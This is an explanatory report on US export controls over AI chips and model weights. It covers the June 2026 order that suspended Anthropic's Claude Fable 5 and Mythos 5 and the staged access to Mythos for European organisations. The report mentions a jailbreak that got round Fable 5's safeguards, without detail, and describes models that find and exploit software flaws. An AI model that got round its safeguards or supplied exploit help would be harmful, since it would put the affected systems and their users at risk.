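# American export controls on advanced AI models and their effects on European companies and supply chains

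## How can American export law reach a European company?

American export controls require a seller to get the US government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or before sharing them with foreigners in the United States. In AI, the government had used these controls mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to a service that European companies were already using. It directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. European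 companies lost the service even if they had never filled in an American export form. Why the law could reach them depends on what an AI model is made of and what the US government counts as an export.

### Weights, access and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer first writes an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. At that stage the outputs are close to meaningless. The developer then trains the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the fullest official account of why the weights matter. It is a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that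 runs export controls on commercial technology. Architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, whereas a frontier model's weights take thousands of advanced chips and several months or more to produce. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can more easily remove its developer's safeguards against, for example, requests for help with a chemical weapon.

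Few customers hold a model's weights. Most businesses buy API access, so the weights stay on the provider's servers while the customer's software sends requests and receives answers over the internet. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone may download them and run them on their own machines. Both arrangements require advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large models, and American companies design most of those chips.

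Model weights, chips and API access have to be controlled in different ways. Weights can be copied freely once they have gone abroad, and no later order can recall them, so a government has to act before the transfer. A government can enforce a limit on the number of chips because they are physical objects it can count, and large clusters are hard to hide. With API access, the model stays with the provider, which can refuse the next request. This makes the control immediate and reversible, provided the provider knows who is asking. If American policy changes, weights and chips already in a European company's hands will keep working, but the company can use an API only as long as the provider is free to serve it.

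### What the law counts as an export

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR define an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Emailing a design file from Seattle to Lyon is an export, and so is sending a server by ship. A re-export is the movement of such an item from one foreign country to another. A German dealer who sells an American server to a buyer in Serbia is therefore re-exporting and has to check American law, even though both parties are outside the United States and the server does not pass through it on the way to Serbia. The EAR also cover some transfers from one owner to another within a single foreign country. In each case the item remains subject to American law after it leaves the United States, and this is mostly how European companies encounter the regulations.

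A deemed export is the disclosure of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows such material to a Polish colleague, the law treats the disclosure as an export to Poland. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose. A similar rule covers deemed re-exports, which take place outside the United States. For example, a French company that holds controlled American technology may need permission before sharing it with an Indian employee in Paris.

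These definitions apply much less clearly to API access. The user of a remote model never sees the weights, and BIS advisory opinions going back to 2009 have treated remote computing as a service outside the EAR, so long as no controlled software or technology passes to the user. After the June directive, Greenberg Traurig nevertheless advised companies to prepare for controls on API calls, and to consider that foreign employees or contractors might reach a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent that routes requests to it. This advice was cautious and written during an emergency, and no court has endorsed it, but it shows how broadly a careful legal department now thinks the idea of a deemed export might apply.

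Whether an export needs a licence depends first on how the item is classified. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. In 4E091, which BIS created for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An American item not on the list still falls under the EAR, in a residual class called EAR99, but it can usually be exported without a licence unless the destination, recipient or intended use is forbidden.

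A licence permits a particular transaction. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let a company proceed without applying if it meets the stated conditions.

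Under Part 744 of the EAR, BIS can require a licence for specified exports by writing to a single company, without issuing a general rule. It can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that the exports will reach a prohibited use or user. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters, after the wording of the regulation. They take effect on receipt, and BIS does not have to publish them or ask for comments. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received one in August 2022 about sales of its A100 and H100 processors to China and Russia, some weeks before BIS published general chip controls. It received another in April 2025 about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The June directive had the same outward form, with one addressee and compliance within hours. A European customer of the addressee has no part in the procedure and may learn of the letter only when deliveries stop.

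### Goods made in Europe with American technology

A product made in Europe can still be subject to the EAR under two rules. The *de minimis* rule applies if controlled American components make up more than a set share of the product's value, generally 25 per cent but 10 per cent for some destinations. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American parts. The product must be made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology. Each version of the rule adds a second condition about where the product is going or who will receive it.

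American export law can apply to goods made in Europe if the equipment used to make them is a product of American technology or software. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), two German subsidiaries of Bosch produced sensors and automotive software using chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of such technology or software and counted as major components of the plants. Bosch knew that the end users would be Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, or its affiliates, so a 2020 version of the rule required American licences for the German goods. In June 2026 BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million. It observed that Bosch's small team for American export controls had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the rule when it appeared. The Justice Department declined to prosecute,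 citing the company's voluntary disclosure and cooperation.

The version for advanced chips has the widest reach. AI processors are made on production lines, many of them in Taiwan, that depend on American software and equipment, so a chip above the performance threshold will normally fall under the EAR whether its designer is Nvidia or a European company. In January 2025 BIS extended this version from particular groups of countries to every destination, and it has kept that scope since. A chip under the EAR does not automatically need a licence, but Washington can require one later without first having to establish jurisdiction.

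### The 2025 rule on model weights

Until 2025 BIS tried to slow the spread of AI by controlling hardware. It restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, extended the restrictions to more destinations in 2023, and in 2024 created a faster export process for data centres it had vetted. In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due from 15 May 2025. The rule controlled model weights for the first time, under the new entry 4E091.

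The entry covered closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, if training took 10^26 or more computational operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years for that, and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that training compute is only a proxy for capability and left room for better measures. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered them too, so controlling them would have achieved little. The rule did not control open-weight models or moderately retrained versions of them. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, on the ground that nobody would bother to steal them. The rule imposed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs. BIS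 presented this as an advantage, because people around the world could keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

A further provision extended the foreign direct product rule to models. If a developer outside the United States trained a model above the threshold on controlled chips, the model's weights were subject to the EAR. The provision treated the data centre as the plant and the chips as its major components. A French laboratory that trained such a model in France, with French staff, and kept it closed would have needed an American licence to transfer the weights to a Polish customer.

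BIS first required a licence for advanced chips and covered model weights going to any destination, allies included, and then made exceptions for the United States and 18 other countries. Ten of these are EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The list left out the other 17 members: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. BIS gave two criteria for inclusion, government measures against diversion and a business environment in which firms would use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its partners. It did not explain country by country why, for example, Spain met them and Portugal did not. EU membership was not a criterion, although the EU has a single market and a common export-control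 regulation.

Companies in the ten favoured members could buy any number of chips once they had signed a certificate. Poland, like most of the remaining seventeen members, was in a middle group with limits on how many chips could be bought. BIS set these limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. The last column of the table uses that figure to convert the limits into numbers of H100s.

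| Route to advanced chips | Who could use it | Ceiling | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for favoured countries | Companies located and headquartered on the list | None | No limit |
| Exception for small orders | Buyers outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in the middle group | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 50,000 |
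| National validated end user | Data-centre operators that had passed American vetting | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 rising to 320,000 |

Vetted operators in the middle group could have built large clusters, but BIS set their ceilings to keep those clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

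### A French and a Polish buyer

Suppose that, under this rule, two domestically owned software companies, one French and one Polish, had each tried to buy API access to an American frontier model, a copy of a closed American model's weights to run on its own premises, and 3,000 H100s.

API access would have cost them the same effort, which is to say none beyond the provider's own terms. Neither needed a licence.

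The French and Polish companies would have faced different rules for receiving model weights. The French company could have received them under the exception for favoured countries, if it met BIS's security conditions for storage. The Polish company would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial. Moving the project to Paris would not have helped, because the exception excluded any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favoured countries. A French-owned data centre in Warsaw, however, could have held the same weights without a licence. Developers of frontier models rarely give their weights to customers, so the licence requirement would have mattered less to an ordinary Polish software firm than to a Polish cloud company hoping to host an American model, or to a Polish laboratory training its own. If such a laboratory had rented American servers for a training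 run above the threshold, it would have needed a licence to transfer the resulting weights to Poland.

The Polish company would have faced more paperwork and less certainty than the French one when buying the chips. The French buyer would have signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies off the list or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091, and then taken delivery. The Polish buyer's order would have come to about 47 million TPP, more than the small-order exception allowed in a year. It could have spread the purchase over two years or applied for a licence with a firm purchase order attached. BIS would have presumed approval as long as the national allocation lasted, and this one order would have used up 6 per cent of Poland's allocation until the end of 2027. Once other Polish buyers had taken the rest,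 BIS would have switched to a policy of denial. The Polish government could have bargained for up to twice the allocation by giving Washington assurances about security, and a large operator could have sought validated status.

The rule would also have limited the French company's ability to build data centres for the Polish buyer. Companies from favoured countries could apply for a universal authorisation to set up data centres in most of the world, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in favoured countries and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country, including Poland. Neither buyer had needed an American licence for the chips before January 2025, so the rule would have created a new division within the single market.

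### From non-enforcement to repeal

Nvidia had attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, and in April 2025 seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports their argument that buyers facing American limits would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and write a simpler one. BIS said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a research firm. Poland was one of those countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

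The announcement did not repeal 4E091, however, which stayed in the regulations for eighteen months. BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of the framework to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May 2026, in response to a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that a blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. It told exporters of chips and covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to pursue a violation.

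So 4E091 was valid law, though dormant, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic a month later. *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* (Becker, 2026), a report in the German trade press, states that the June directive rested on 4E091, but it cites no document. The directive also does not match the 2025 rule well. The rule did not restrict API access, which is what customers lost in June. It also waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of American companies, yet the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which would be odd if the department had relied on the rule's central provision five months earlier. The text of 4E091 could not have supported the order alone, so perhaps the directive borrowed the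 classification and added its own requirement by individual notice.

That November document, an interim final rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of chips, removed entry 4E091 with effect from 19 November 2026. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investor newsletter, the rule also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights, the definition of model weights, the favoured list and the ceilings on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms the removal of 4E091 and notes that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

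For the two imaginary buyers this is mostly good news. The new rule doesn't require a chip licence for France or Poland, and the control list no longer has an entry for AI model weights, so the United States has stopped treating the two companies differently. But the rules on weights are now harder to predict. Under 4E091, a company could look up a threshold, a list of countries, an exemption for open models and an assurance about API access. Closed American weights now fall into the residual class EAR99, and BIS can still control them by letter, one developer at a time. It has published no threshold from which a European customer could work out which model the next letter might concern. Comments on the interim rule are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS's summary of the rule mentions no successor to 4E091.

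## What happened when Washington restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards against requests to find or exploit software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive work. On the night of 12 June both models became unavailable to all customers. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

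### From release to shutdown

The first warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around some of its safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those made by Anthropic's rivals, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

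Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened next. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would say nothing more about the threat. The models were still up at 5:21 pm (11:21 pm in Paris and Berlin), when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had switched both models off by about 10 pm (4 am on Saturday in Paris and Berlin), but its older models kept working.

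Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times published its report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not give a reason for the order or an end date.

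### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied to users according to their citizenship or permanent residence, wherever they were. An online service may have a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. If Anthropic had blocked only connections from abroad, a Dutch student in Boston could still have used the models, and each of her requests might have been a violation. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, explaining that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

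Business customers made the sorting even harder. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that builds software for lawyers, has some Canadian developers who work from Canada. To keep serving such a customer lawfully, Anthropic would have had to know who at the company was using its models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in California. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that these employees might have included researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

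Officials may have wanted to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone all along. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they did, and that they used export law because it was available. The 1 pm demand supports this reading because it was for a complete shutdown, regardless of nationality. So does an official's remark in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. But Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. Both could be true, although officials made their ninety-minute demand first.

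### Two accounts of one weakness

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and officials who spoke anonymously gave the administration's side. Sacks wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the control (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official described the company's response to the warning as "recklessness". In the same article, an official complained that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to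 Anthropic replied that there was no retreat and that its executives had been in touch with the White House within fifteen minutes.

Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it had revealed in other people's software were minor and already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic later tested more models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

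Anthropic was judging its own product, but Amazon and the government both had the evidence and could have contradicted its assessment. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that "it wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, he referred to a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department but did not name any finding.

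The comparison with other models did not fully address the officials' concern. One of them told Axios that rival models were not considered national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, so on this view any way around them was alarming, whatever the first person to use it happened to find. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak did not give access to those abilities. It said it had deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had worked only on requests within that margin. The officials quoted by Fox Business believed that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities, but the evidence that is public favours Anthropic's account.

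Whether Anthropic refused to act is harder to settle, because anonymous sources contradict one another. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who gives the company's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything", and a source close to Anthropic, who denies any refusal. Both may be reporting honestly. Anthropic's executives spent part of that Friday arguing that the finding was trivial, which would have sounded like a refusal to an official who had already decided otherwise. The demand to "fix it or withdraw it" left withdrawal as the only option, because nobody could have repaired the safeguards in ninety minutes. The repair that eventually satisfied the government came more than two weeks later.

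The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had got hold of Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, add that Anthropic had added about fifty organisations to its list of approved Mythos users after the government cleared an earlier list, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off one such company when asked. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

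Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon before the directive. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label the company was challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that some observers therefore saw the directive as punishment. Sacks denied any connection between the directive and the dispute.

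### The authorities Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department send an "is informed" letter when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision depends on 4E091, the dormant entry for model weights, so the German trade-press report that the directive was based on that entry was probably mistaken.

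Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for the whole world. If officials feared Chinese access, that would explain the worldwide rule, since an intelligence service in one country can open an account in another. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly says that the Commerce Department sends "is informed" letters fairly regularly but had never sent one this broad.

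### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model, and the government's case differs for each.

The models' weights are the clearest candidate for controlled technology. But they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected the foreign employees who worked with them but not ordinary customers.

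The argument about outputs starts from the EAR's definition of technology, which covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer might be controlled technology, and sending it to Lyon might be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two objections. First, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and never named the controlled items that their answers might help to build. Second, BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, and a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet given.

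The remaining question is whether BIS can control access, which is what European customers lost. The advisory opinions that place remote computing outside the EAR, the latest from 2014, were all still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly have been needed if BIS already had that power. The Commerce Department's best counterargument is probably distillation, the practice of putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another one on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If distillation can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can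 work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not finished programs.

So the directive's legal basis was strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers and weakest when applied to a European company that sends a question and gets text back.

### Notice, review and the courts

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what technical evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that, as they read section 4817(b)(2)(B), must come before it identifies a technology as emerging.

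Kessler's testimony in July answered part of this. He said there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. That may well be right for section 744.22, but it does not resolve the members' question about section 4817, the other provision Lutnick had cited. If Kessler is right about the letters, BIS only had to tell the company in writing that it needed a licence, which Lutnick had done.

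A court could in principle have intervened. Challengers usually ask federal judges to set aside an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that law. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable 5 counted as informational material, which American sanctions law protects. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to vacate the directive. Anthropic stayed out of the case and said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing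 partnership".

Lawyers disagreed about the likely result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also violate the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as a form of speech. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government would lose, because judges give it leeway on national security. Some commentators had predicted in March that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would not survive its first court challenge, but it was still in force in June. Bullock has the stronger argument on API access, but getting an injunction quickly mattered more to Legion. The Commerce Department lifted the controls seven days after the company sued, before a court could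 settle what counts as an export.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can yet build. On 17 June Trump and Amodei sat in the same room at the G7 summit in France, and the next day Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

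Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. In a second letter, dated 26 June, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted even though it had stronger safeguards. The government could name every organisation that would get Mythos 5, but it could not name every member of the public who would use Fable 5. On 30 June a third letter lifted the controls on both models.

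| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Small group of vetted organisations |
| 12 June, about 10 pm Eastern | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Listed American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff may use it |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Back for approved American organisations, with other partners still under discussion |

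Accounts of how long the restrictions lasted differ because they use different end dates or round the figure. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts 18 days to the letter of 30 June, while the German broadcaster DW wrote of "about three weeks". European companies that used Fable 5 directly from Anthropic were without it from the early hours of 13 June until 1 July. Those that bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised to restore access there only "as quickly as possible". Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme did not regain the model as soon as the licence requirement ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

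In the third letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a fuller list the same day. It will give designated agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It will also share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work with competitors towards a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which might have prevented the dispute of 12 June.

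Anthropic also changed the product by training a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company said the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Customers in Europe and elsewhere got back a slightly more restrictive model, because the new filter stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one did.

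Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and customers had no say at any stage. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models and invited developers to show their models to the government up to thirty days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

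## Who gets the newest American models when no ban is in force?

European companies can wait months for a new American model even when no export ban is in force, because developers now release their most capable models in stages, first to organisations they choose and later, perhaps, to everyone else. Since June 2026, the US government has been involved in choosing those organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Claude Mythos 5 on 30 June, and no export order blocked access in July or August, but the European Commission could not announce until 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the model.

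### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began releasing Mythos in stages in early April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at about fifty. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) names nine of them: Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All nine are based in the United States. In Europe, only British organisations had early access that spring, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*.

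The European Commission had to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos because it had no clear power to demand it. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's commentary from May, cites POLITICO's reporting that the EU had been largely absent from discussions about the model. It was unclear whether even the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had seen it. The EU's AI Act covers models that a developer places on the European market and systems whose output is used in the Union. CMS was unsure whether the act would cover a model that its developer blocks in Europe but that somebody uses to break into European computers. Anthropic could also have tried to invoke the act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market.

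On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, once each met its security requirements. They included operators of power, water, healthcare and communications networks. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of countries that the *Financial Times* got from a person familiar with the matter. Eight are European: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The seven EU members among them were all on the favoured list in the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, and Poland was on neither list.

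That may be a coincidence. The newspaper named fourteen countries, fewer than Anthropic counted, so its list was incomplete. Anthropic also used a criterion that put small countries at a disadvantage without judging them politically. It looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and it estimated that for most of the partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A Latvian electricity company could hardly qualify, even if it badly needed the help.

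Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA would be the first EU agency in the programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). About a hundred days later, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, counted from the model's release to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, which would put their start in April.

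The June directive can explain only 18 of those hundred days. For the rest, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a Dutch report based on agency copy, points to hard bargaining over how far ENISA would be allowed to use the model. The US government may also have been involved, since Anthropic was still settling foreign partners' access with it after the directive ended. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, as Regnier said in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI could evidently supply ENISA with a leading model that summer, which suggests that much of the delay over Mythos was particular to Anthropic and its dealings with Washington.

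### What a defender loses by waiting

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as it is to the software's owner. If the owner has it first, they can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Someone has to check that the flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the program and write a repair, called a patch, which every user then has to install. Anthropic reported that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and that checking and patching had become the slow part. A company that starts scanning in June instead of April has two months less to do the same work.

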